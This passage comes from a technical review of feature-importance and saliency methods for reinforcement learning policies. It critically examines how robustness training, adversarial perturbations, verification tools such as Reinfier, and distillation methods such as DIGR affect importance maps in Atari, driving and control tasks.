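Yang and colleagues applied Reinfier to Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its inputs are recent values of latency inflation (whether delays are growing), the latency ratio (the current delay relative to the lowest one) and the send ratio (data sent relative to data received). They tested four observations, each with four tolerances from 0.001 to 1. Latency inflation always needed the smallest change, but the order of the other two varied with the observation.

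They then computed the largest change in output for a fixed $\epsilon$, which they call sensitivity, and latency inflation again had the greatest effect. They present this as confirmation, but the two measurements are not independent because both come from the same curve, which gives a feature's largest possible change in output at every $\epsilon$. Sensitivity is the height of the curve at a chosen $\epsilon$, and importance depends on the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the curve reaches a chosen tolerance. The two rankings can differ only if the curves of two features cross, as they do in the saturated example. At a tolerance of 1, $x_1$ ranks first, with a distance of 1 compared with 1.80 for $x_3$, but at a tolerance of 2, $x_3$ ranks first, with 1.91 compared with 2 for $x_1$.

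Differences in units may also explain part of the result. In two of the properties that Yang and colleagues verify on the same network, latency inflation ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 and the send ratio from 2 to 100, so an error of 0.1 is five times the width of the first range but about 0.1% of the second. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that a small departure from zero latency inflation signals an unstable network and calls for a strong reaction. This is plausible, but separating it from the effect of scale would require comparing the features using errors scaled to each one's normal variation.

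### Training on the distance

Robustness training can also use the smallest change, as long as it is measured across all features together. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) calls this distance the robust radius of a policy at a state. A radius larger than the perturbation budget in every state certifies the return, as the output bounds did in Pong.

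Computing the exact radius of an ordinary network takes a lot of computation. SortRL uses a special architecture in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can then lower the best action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise the second-best action's by at most $\epsilon$. The radius is therefore at least half the gap between the two scores, and the agent can calculate this bound from the network's output every time it acts.

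The network learns by imitating an ordinary policy trained beforehand. A second loss term widens the gap up to a chosen threshold, but only in states where the network already matches that policy. This avoids searching for a worst observation in every training step. Unlike Reinfier's distances, the radius does not show which feature the decision depends on.

### Mapping all nearby states with the same action

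When the features take only a few discrete values, a program can try the possibilities without a verifier. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. It measures the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in the numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that differs.

The program starts from the state to be explained and queries the policy on all states one step away, then on their neighbours, and so on. If the action is unchanged, the program adds the state to the robustness region and continues the search from there. If the action differs, it records the state as a counterfactual and does not search onward from it. Because the search moves outwards one step at a time, the first counterfactuals it finds show the smallest changes that alter the decision. The same run also maps the whole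 connected region in which the decision holds.

Their main test is Taxi, a game on a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The game has 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger location and destination. When the taxi is at the passenger's landmark, the fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The region then contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action. In another state, the agent drives south towards the passenger, and the region covers 125 states.

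There are four destinations, so one of them must also change the pickup. That one is presumably the passenger's own landmark, a combination the agent sees only after a trip has ended and there is no action left to choose. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that a region can include states the agent could never reach. The counterfactuals can also include such states, which explain little about how the agent actually plays.

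The size of a region doesn't measure quality either. A half-trained agent had a region of one state while driving the wrong way, and the researchers interpret this as confusion, but they interpret the three-state region for the pickup as precision. In MiniGrid, another grid game, they call a region of two states brittle. Each interpretation relies on knowing what the agent ought to do. Robustness training doesn't use that knowledge and would try to enlarge every region within its budget. If that budget let an adversary shift the taxi's reported position by one cell, the penalty would discourage the agent from distinguishing the pickup cell from its neighbours, which it has to do to play well.

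The distance also has units, though they are less obvious than a sensor's. Moving the taxi by one cell counts as much as moving the passenger to the opposite corner of the map, and describing the locations by coordinates would give different minimal changes. The number of states to query also grows quickly with distance. With 11 numerical features, the number of readings in Hopper, about 57,000 combinations lie within five steps and 18 million within ten. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the nearest counterfactual. It still finds all the smallest changes, but it maps the region only up to that distance.

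## How robustness training changes importance maps

Robustness training changes a policy's weights, so it also changes the policy's importance maps. Many researchers believe that it improves the maps, because image classifiers trained against small perturbations produce maps that look cleaner to people. There is less evidence for policies. It comes mostly from one researcher's experiments on Atari games, and some of it conflicts.

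### Cleaner maps from image classifiers

An ordinary classifier's gradient map usually looks like scattered noise, while a robust classifier's map often shows the outline of the object. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this is a general property of robust networks and not just a side effect of adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case perturbed inputs. For a linear classifier the reason is geometric. If the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has length

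$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image $x$ and the gradient $w$. The classifier that is hardest to fool on a given image is therefore the one whose gradient map most resembles the image. The paper finds that the link weakens in non-linear networks. Resemblance is also a poor test of a map, since a program that ignored the network and traced the object's edges would pass it.

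*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, reports that the type of perturbation budget used in training affects the maps. Limiting the perturbation's overall Euclidean length gave maps that were better at emphasising important features, while limiting each pixel separately gave maps that were better at identifying unimportant ones. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that robust models produce more plausible-looking explanations but that fidelity is hard to measure.

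In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ten easy classes of larger photographs (ImageNette), then measured several properties of each network. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Measure | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
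| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Sparsity of plain gradient map | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Instability relative to output | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Removal test, plain gradient | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Removal test, integrated gradients | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The sparsity measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score the same and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total score. The index rose sharply on the first two datasets but hardly at all on ImageNette, possibly because the perturbation budget was about 25 grey levels for the first two and only one for ImageNette. Robustness training for Atari policies normally uses a budget of one grey level too.

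The removal test degrades the input and measures how far accuracy falls, so a higher number is better. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. Adversarial training improved three of the six results, left one unchanged and slightly lowered two, so the sparser maps were not consistently more accurate.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude from the third row that adversarial training can make explanations less stable. Part of this result may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. A robust network's logits change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable. When they added noise and compared the maps directly, the robust networks' maps changed less than the ordinary networks' maps.

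They also showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience plain gradient maps for FMNIST and CIFAR-10, and asked how much they agreed that the map made them trust the classification. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for robust ones. But the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on these datasets, so a cleaner map can make people trust a less accurate classifier more.

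*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) looks for a similar effect inside a language model. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, 276 internal features accounted for 90% of the attribution after adversarial training, compared with 343 after ordinary training. On a number-comparison task the counts were 63 and 90, but the adversarially trained model was also worse at the task. Zeroing each feature and measuring the change in output gave the same overall result, although one of three training runs on the name task showed the opposite.

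### Why a limit on each pixel favours sparse gradients

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Within a small budget $\epsilon$, a network is nearly linear, so the worst-case formula for linear scores holds approximately, with the gradient in place of the weights. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on the summed absolute gradient, $\|\nabla f\|_1$. This penalty favours sparse gradients. For two pixels, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. For the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 Atari frame, the penalty on an evenly spread gradient is 84 times the penalty on a gradient of the same length concentrated on one pixel. If the adversary's budget instead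 limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the gradient, so sparse and spread-out gradients of the same length are penalised equally.

Their theorem covers two-layer networks that separate two classes. The training objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss: a penalty for the worst change within the budget $\epsilon$, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small and has strength $\lambda$. The amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit, while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at the same rate. Some sequence of the best networks then approaches a classifier that minimises

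$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, p(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss. Here $p$ is the density of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$. In this limit, the penalty only chooses between classifiers that are equally good at the task.

In a two-dimensional example, Lunk and colleagues assigned labels inside a central square by coin flip, so the data did not determine the decision boundary there. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wound around individual data points. When robustness training limited the perturbation of each coordinate separately, large parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there had only one sizeable component. Limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length instead produced a roughly diagonal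 boundary.

The theorem does not cover deep networks or budgets of a fixed size. Its objective also matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, and it describes networks that come very close to the best possible objective, which real training may not reach. The experiments extend further. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradients became smaller and more concentrated as the budget grew. Lunk and colleagues checked the concentration with Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the gradient's overall size:

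$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $d$ the number of inputs. It is 0 for a flat map and 1 for a single non-zero entry. In a two-layer network that told frogs from ships, adversarial training raised it from about 0.12 to 0.20, while weight decay had no effect. When they trained a deep network with a Euclidean limit instead, the summed gradient changed but Hoyer sparsity did not rise. This is a convincing control, because the theory predicts sparsity for one kind of budget and not for the other.

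A sparse map may still be a wrong explanation. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the labels "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. Even for these wrong labels, the robust network's maps were sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's. A clean pattern is therefore weak evidence that the highlighted pixels support a label. A dark area may also contain a saturated feature that the network still depends on, or a feature that duplicates one it uses.

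The argument carries over to the robustness penalty for DQNs. To first order, the most an adversary can do for a rival action $a$ against the preferred action $a^*$ is to raise the difference between their Q-values to

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*) + \epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_s\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*)\big]\big\|_1.$$

Training therefore penalizes the summed absolute gradient of this difference wherever the preferred action's lead is too small, which should make gradient maps of the agent's preference sparser. The approximation cannot predict the effect on removal scores, which use much larger changes. Training for cleaner gradient maps may also improve robustness, since Xing and colleagues found that policies trained this way resisted several attacks better.

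### The frequencies of the smallest perturbations

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared Atari policies trained with double DQN to policies trained with the robustness penalty from Zhang et al. (2020). Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbations that fooled each policy, then used a Fourier transform to split them by spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies to differences between neighbouring pixels. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that fooled the robust policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the double DQN policies.

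Robustness training may therefore leave policies relatively vulnerable to smooth changes. This would fit Korkmaz's later finding that robust policies handle altered brightness worse than ordinary ones, since a uniform change in brightness has the lowest frequency. But the Fourier analysis describes the shape of the smallest perturbation, and it would give the same result if a robust policy resisted fine-grained changes much better than an ordinary policy and smooth changes equally well.

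The two groups of perturbations may also come from different kinds of states. Korkmaz kept only perturbations of less than one grey level per pixel, the limit used in training, and reports that the attack overcame the certified defence. An attack within that limit cannot succeed in a state with a valid certificate, so these successes must come from uncertified states, which were common in RoadRunner. The robust policies' perturbations therefore come from the states where the defence was weakest, while an ordinary policy is probably vulnerable in most states.

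### KMAP and HMAP

In the same paper, Korkmaz introduces two removal scores that set one pixel at a time to zero. Let $Z_{ij}(s)$ be the observation with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero. KMAP is the estimated cost of the action that the policy then chooses:

$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s),a)\big).$$

Both Q-values are for the true observation, so the score measures how much worse the new action is in the agent's real situation. HMAP turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and computes the cross-entropy between the policy's outputs before and after the change:

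$$H(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi\big(Z_{ij}(s),a\big).$$

The algorithms sum each pixel's scores over the states in the test episodes. Korkmaz measures how spread out the resulting map is with the ratio $\|K\|_1/\|K\|_2$ (or the same ratio for HMAP) and with the entropy of the softmax of the pixel scores. Both are smaller when the scores are concentrated in fewer pixels. Each table cell gives the value for the ordinary policy, then for the robust one.

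| Game | KMAP ratio | HMAP ratio | KMAP entropy | HMAP entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 53.7 → 20.5 | 83.9999 → 83.9159 | 8.83 → 0.08 | 8.86 → 0.57 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 → 4.9 | 84.0000 → 83.9999 | 0.0055 → 0.0000 | 8.86 → 0.54 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 → 11.3 | 84.0000 → 84.0000 | 1.23 → 0.70 | 8.86 → 8.86 |
| Pong | 49.8 → 2.0 | 84.0000 → 83.9999 | 8.86 → 8.57 | 8.86 → 8.86 |

In all four games, KMAP was sparser for the robust policy than for the ordinary one, and the high scores were often in different places. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy's high scores formed several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't enter, while the robust policy's formed a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the high scores moved from the area where the agent plays to a regular grid after robustness training. In BankHeist, the pattern was similar for both policies, and the ordinary policy's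 high scores were on the fuel gauge. Korkmaz concludes that robustness training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones, and suggests that it separates a policy's vulnerability from the features that matter for the game.

### What the two tables measure

KMAP gives a pixel a score of zero unless blacking out that pixel alone changes the action, so it mostly shows which pixels can change a close decision. Suppose a policy has Q-values of 3, 1 and 0, and blacking out a pixel lowers the first to 1.5. The action stays the same, so the pixel scores zero. In another state the Q-values are 3.00 and 2.99, and blacking out a pixel raises the second to 3.01. This pixel scores 0.01, although it changes the Q-values far less than the first pixel did.

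Robustness training widens the gap between the best two actions, so fewer pixels can change the chosen action. This alone could make KMAP sparser. A policy whose action no single pixel could change would have an empty map, however much it relied on the ball. If $k$ pixels have equal scores and all others are zero, the ratio is $\sqrt k$, so the figures for Pong correspond to about 2,480 pixels for the ordinary policy and four for the robust one. A policy that plays Pong well surely depends on more than four pixels. The test episodes probably contained very few changes of action, in which case the location of the remaining scores is partly due to chance.

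HMAP has a different problem. Cross-entropy is the sum of two terms,

$$H(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a) + D_{KL}\big(\pi(s,\cdot)\,\|\,\pi(Z_{ij}(s),\cdot)\big),$$

and the first, the policy's own entropy, is the same for every pixel. If the policy is undecided between six actions, this term is about 1.8, while blacking out one pixel may change the second term by a ten-thousandth. The map is then almost flat. A perfectly flat map of 84 × 84 pixels has a ratio of exactly 84, which is what the table shows to within a tenth. A ratio of 83.9999 means that the pixel scores typically differ from their average by about 0.15%. These figures therefore contain almost no information about sparsity, and using the KL divergence alone would remove the constant.

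The softmax entropy depends on the scale of the scores. For 7,056 pixels, its maximum is $\ln 7056 = 8.86$. A map with one pixel at 0.01 and the rest at zero has almost this entropy, although it could not be sparser. Multiplying the map by 10,000 reduces the entropy to almost zero. The scale depends on the game's rewards and the number of states in the sum, so comparing entropies between games or policies means little.

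The ratio and the entropy also contradict each other. For the ordinary BankHeist policy, the KMAP ratio corresponds to weight spread evenly over about 1,475 pixels, but the entropy of 0.0055 implies that one pixel has nearly all the weight. The robust policy's HMAP in the same game has a similar conflict, since its ratio implies a flat map but its entropy implies that the weight is concentrated on one or two pixels.

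Of the four columns, only the KMAP ratio is both informative and independent of scale. It contains the same information as Hoyer sparsity, which in Pong would rise from 0.41 to 0.99. Interpreting this rise would require knowing how many action changes each map contains. Claims about new sensitivities need a further baseline, because two ordinary policies trained from different random weights may also have high scores in different places.

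As with other removal scores, KMAP's changes usually far exceed the training budget, and a pixel that is already black scores zero.

### Sensitive directions shared across games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tests whether a perturbation computed for one frame also works on others. The experiment takes a small perturbation that changes the action in one random state, scales it to a fixed length, and adds it to every frame of another episode. Random noise of the same length has little effect. "Impact" is the loss of score as a fraction of the largest possible loss, which comes from always choosing the worst action.

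With a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that favours sparse perturbations, a single direction had an impact of 0.96 in RoadRunner and 1.0 in Pong, compared with at most 0.08 for noise in any of the six games. Directions computed in one game often worked in another, with impacts from 0.31 to 0.99. In James Bond, one fixed direction had a larger impact (0.61) than a new perturbation computed for every frame (0.10), because it kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles. The size of the impact therefore depends partly on how much repeating an action hurts performance in that game.

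The last experiment applied perturbations computed on ordinary policies to robust ones.

| Robust policy | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary and robust policies share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The table supports a weaker claim, that directions harmful to an ordinary policy also harm a robust one far more than random noise does. A direction computed on the robust policy might do much more damage. The perturbations may also have exceeded the budget used in robustness training, because Korkmaz chose their length based on how much random noise the policies could tolerate.

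### Sensitive directions over time

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) combines the gradients from many states. The method computes the gradient $g$ of $-\log \pi(s,a^*)$ in each visited state, which gives the direction in which the policy's confidence in its preferred action $a^*$ falls fastest. It then averages the matrices $gg^\top$ over states and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is the single direction that best matches the gradients overall, and it can be displayed as an image.

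The direction was much more concentrated for robust policies than for ordinary ones, and its large entries lay in different parts of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the length of the gradient also varied far more from state to state for robust policies, which Korkmaz interprets as extreme instability.

Wider gaps between Q-values may account for this variation. With two actions, the gradient of $-\log \pi(s,a^*)$ is proportional to $1 - \pi(s,a^*)$, which is 0.5 when the actions are tied but only 0.007 when their logits differ by 5. A policy that strongly favours one action in most states but is nearly tied in a few will therefore have a flat curve with tall spikes. The absolute size of the gradient matters more for safety than its variation, but Korkmaz plots standardised gradients, which don't show whether the robust policy's spikes are any higher than the ordinary policy's usual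 level.

### Maps of attacked observations

An attack can also change the importance map while the weights stay the same. Korkmaz measures this with a quotient that is 1 if the main direction from one set of states fits another set perfectly and 0 if it doesn't fit at all. For two normal runs of the same ordinary policy, the quotient was 0.84 in BankHeist and 0.49 in Pong, and it fell to 0.28 and 0.04 when one of the runs was under a Carlini–Wagner attack. Part of the fall is because an attacked agent plays differently and reaches different states. The low figure for two normal runs in Pong suggests that the main direction is not very stable there even without an attack.

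Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with removal scores in *ARB4WM*. Their benchmark includes four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a compact model of how the environment changes and use it to choose actions. On a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, they covered one image patch at a time and measured the change in the average action, first on a clean frame and then under five kinds of attack.

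| Agent | Share of score on target, clean | Share on target, attacked | Distance from target, clean | Distance, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% | 10.9 | 13.7 |

The distance is measured from the centre of the map's scores to the target, in pixels of a 64 × 64 image. The share of the scores on the target fell for all four agents, but the centre moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. All the figures come from a single frame of one task, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues present them only as supporting evidence.

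Judging by the table, a target-centred map may not be a sign of robustness. Dreamer-Pro had the largest share on the target both before and after the attacks, yet it was the least robust agent in the full benchmark, and R2-Dreamer was the most robust. Because the comparison uses only one frame, this reversal could easily be chance.

Removal scores are also ambiguous on an attacked frame, because covering a patch both hides that part of the scene and deletes the adversary's perturbation there. A patch of empty background may score high just because covering it weakens the attack. The photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed kept their labels, but these attacked frames lead to a different action, so an accurate map should change.

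### Whether the type of map explains the conflicts

Both gradient maps and removal maps show that robustness training concentrates a network's sensitivity and often shifts it to different parts of the input. The sparser classifier gradients and the more concentrated directions in Korkmaz's 2024 paper both fit the theory of Lunk and colleagues. The KMAP results are also consistent with this pattern, but perhaps only because robust policies change their actions less often.

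The main conflict is that the 2022 result finds directions shared by ordinary and robust policies, while the 2024 result finds that their directions lie in different places. Both results come from gradient-based methods, so the type of map can't explain the conflict, but geometry can. On an 84 × 84 frame, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/84 with the policy's gradient, so a direction with a cosine of 0.3 has about 25 times the effect of noise of the same length. Two maps can have a cosine of 0.3 because they overlap across thousands of faint pixels, even if their brightest pixels are far apart.

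The frequency results are harder to reconcile. In 2021, the smallest perturbations of robust policies shifted towards low frequencies. In 2024, the Fourier transform of the main direction was more evenly spread for robust policies. A concentrated map should have an even spread, since a single bright pixel contains all frequencies equally, but this doesn't fit well with a shift towards smooth patterns. In a linear network, the smallest Euclidean perturbation points along the gradient, so the two analyses should agree in any single state. The disagreement must come from the networks' non-linearity, the choice of states, or the merging of many gradients into one direction, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

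There is little direct evidence about how robustness training affects the blur maps and object masks that analysts commonly use on policies. Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to perturbation-based explanations. A proper test would involve training several ordinary and several robust policies for each game, computing both gradient and blur maps on the same frames, and checking whether the maps differ more between the two groups than within each group.

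## Using importance scores to train, repair or attack a policy

Researchers can use importance scores to change a policy as well as to describe it. A training algorithm can penalise a network for reacting to low-scoring features, or give the agent extra practice at high-scoring moments. An attacker can use the same scores to decide what to disturb. Any mistake in the scores then carries over into the new policy or the attack. Once training has used a score, that score is no longer independent evidence about the policy.

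### Copying a policy and cleaning up its gradient map

Xing and colleagues' method, DIGR (distillation with selective input gradient regularization), produces a policy whose fast gradient map resembles the slow blur map of an existing policy. In the driving simulator CARLA, computing a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map 0.0021 seconds. The simulated camera delivers an image every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 new images arrive before the blur map of the first is ready.

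The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the ordinary way (the teacher) and record some of the states it visits.
2. Compute the teacher's blur map for each recorded state, and divide each map by its highest score.
3. Train a new network (the student), starting from random weights, to give the same action probabilities as the teacher. This is called policy distillation.
4. At the same time, penalise the student's gradient map on the recorded states wherever the teacher's blur map is low.

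Steps 3 and 4 minimise a single loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[M_i(s) \le \lambda\big]\, G_i(s)\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded states, $N$ the number of input features, $M$ the teacher's blur map, $G$ the student's gradient map (also scaled to a maximum of 1), $\pi_t$ the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $d$ the distribution of states that the student visits. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\lambda$ was 0.1, so the loss penalises the gradient at any pixel whose score is at most a tenth of the frame's top score. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.01.

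Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, tested DIGR on Breakout, motorway driving in CARLA, and Red-Fetch-Green, a small grid game in which a red agent has to pick up a green object and leave a blue and a yellow one alone. They computed 10,000 blur maps for Breakout, 2,500 for CARLA and 1,000 for Red-Fetch-Green. The students performed about as well as their teachers.

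To judge the maps, they collected 10,000 states of Red-Fetch-Green. They counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty floor as unimportant, but left out the walls and the other objects, whose influence is uncertain. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one.

| Policy and map | Total score, important | Total score, unimportant | AUC |
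| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Teacher, blur | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Teacher, SARFA | 58.4 | 42.2 | 0.895 |
| Student, plain gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The student's map has the highest AUC, but guided backpropagation got within 0.004 of it on the original policy, without any retraining. The loss penalises gradients on the floor, so the zero there shows only that the training worked. The student's decisions could still depend on the floor, because a saturated feature also has almost no gradient.

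The formula for the gradient map has a blind spot too. Its score for feature $i$, before scaling, is

$$\Big|\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i}\Big| = \frac12\,\Big|\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2\Big|,$$

which measures how a feature affects the concentration of the probabilities. If there are two actions and the first has probability $p$, the score is $|(2p-1)\,\partial p/\partial s_i|$. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero for every feature, even one that would tip the decision.

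### Why the student resists attacks better

Xing and colleagues attacked the policies for Red-Fetch-Green and CARLA with the fast gradient sign method, its momentum variant, projected gradient descent and the MAD attack. Students trained with both distillation and the gradient penalty were much more robust than the teachers. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly more robust, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

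*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the vulnerability of neural networks mainly to their strong dependence on local gradients and to the way non-linear features amplify small changes. If an attacker can change every pixel slightly, the largest change they can cause in the policy's output grows with the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose 500 of 16,384 pixels have a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0.1. The sum is about 2,088, and removing the background gradients cuts it to 500. Small gradients across a large background can therefore give an attacker more influence over the output than the important objects do.

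The loss doesn't guarantee this gain, because it scales each gradient map to a maximum of 1. A student can lower its penalty by becoming more sensitive to the ball, which shrinks the background's scaled gradients but leaves the actual ones unchanged. Distillation probably limits this, since a much steeper response would change the action probabilities.

All four attacks also use gradients to find their perturbations. Schott and colleagues describe computing the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the input as the most fundamental operation of such attacks. Flattening the gradients can therefore make a harmful perturbation harder to find without removing it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would be a better test because it doesn't need the policy's gradients. Computing bounds on the policy's output would also be a better test. The published comparison covers only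 ordinary training and distillation. Comparing DIGR with the KL penalty would show whether it is competitive as a defence.

### When the teacher relies on the wrong feature

DIGR lets the student keep relying on whatever the teacher's map highlights. Suppose the teacher is the Breakout agent from Greydanus and colleagues that reads its next move from hint pixels. Its blur map is high at the hint, so DIGR doesn't penalize the student's gradients there. If the ball's score is less than a tenth of the hint's, the loss discourages the student from reacting to the ball. The student may then depend on the hint even more than the teacher did, and its cleaner map could make the policy look more trustworthy.

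Ordinary test games won't reveal the problem, because the hint is correct in all of them. An analyst can detect it by scrambling the hint, leaving the rest of the game unchanged and comparing each policy's return with its normal return. If the teacher's return falls, the teacher was already relying on the hint. If the student's return falls further, retraining has made the problem worse. When nobody knows which feature is suspect, the analyst can alter each high-scoring object that has no role in the rules of the game. Objects that should matter but score low are also worth checking, since the policy may be using a spurious feature instead.

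A training setting can easily change a map, as Xing and colleagues' test of the threshold $\lambda$ shows. When they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 in Breakout, the maps stayed similar up to 0.7, but at 0.9 the loss penalised all the gradients on the paddle, and the paddle's score fell. They conclude that DIGR is not very sensitive to the threshold. But the paddle is just as important to the game at either setting, so its lower score reflects the threshold. Moving the paddle and comparing how the students trained at the two settings react would show whether the policy itself had changed.

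The map can also come from expert annotations, as Xing and colleagues mention, or from another model. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses maps from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and penalises a policy's internal activations outside the highlighted regions. This doesn't automatically preserve the first policy's mistakes, but the map now depends on what the vision-language model marks as important. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the agent's own value function. It keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the rest to guide what the network learns to represent, so an early mistake about which pixels matter could reinforce itself.

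### Retraining until a property is proved

Reintrainer, by Yang and colleagues, uses scores to adjust the reward. The designer first writes down the properties that the policy must have. In Mountain Car, for instance, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and it must not accelerate left while moving right at high speed at the bottom. The method then repeats three stages:

1. Train the policy for several rounds, with a penalty for violating a property.
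2. Ask the verifier, Reinfier, to prove every property. Stop if it succeeds and training has converged.
3. Otherwise, measure the policy's sensitivity to each feature and its distance from satisfying the property, and use both to set new penalties.

The sensitivity score, which Yang and colleagues call density, is the largest change in output when one feature moves by up to $\epsilon$ from the edge of the region where the property applies. The gap is the distance from satisfying the property. If the output must be above 0 but the verifier can only prove that it is above −5, the gap is 5. Once the verifier can prove that the output is above −2, the gap is 2 and the penalty shrinks.

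A violation costs more the deeper the state lies inside the region. With $x_i$ as the scaled depth along feature $i$ and $\rho_i$ as its density, the depth of the state is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \rho_i x_i^2}}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

Suppose a state has a depth of 1 along one feature and 0.1 along another. The result is 0.30 if the densities are 0.1 and 1, but 0.91 if they are 1 and 0.1. A network that wrongly ignores the feature that makes a state dangerous therefore gets a smaller penalty, when it should get a larger one.

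Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six small control tasks, and the verifier proved the required property in all of them. Ordinary training already satisfied the property in three. Reintrainer's rewards were identical to those of ordinary training in two tasks, and in Pendulum the difference (−132.9 compared with −142.9) was small enough that chance could easily explain it, although Yang and colleagues say the rewards were significantly better in every case. Reintrainer's main benefit is the proofs, but training took longer, at 878 seconds compared with 197 in Mountain Car.

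An experiment in Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a rod upright, separates the parts of the penalty. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

| Penalty for a violation | Average return |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | −146.5 |
| Fixed | −153.7 |
| Unscaled distance | −152.9 |
| Scaled distance | −148.6 |
| Scaled distance and density | −151.9 |
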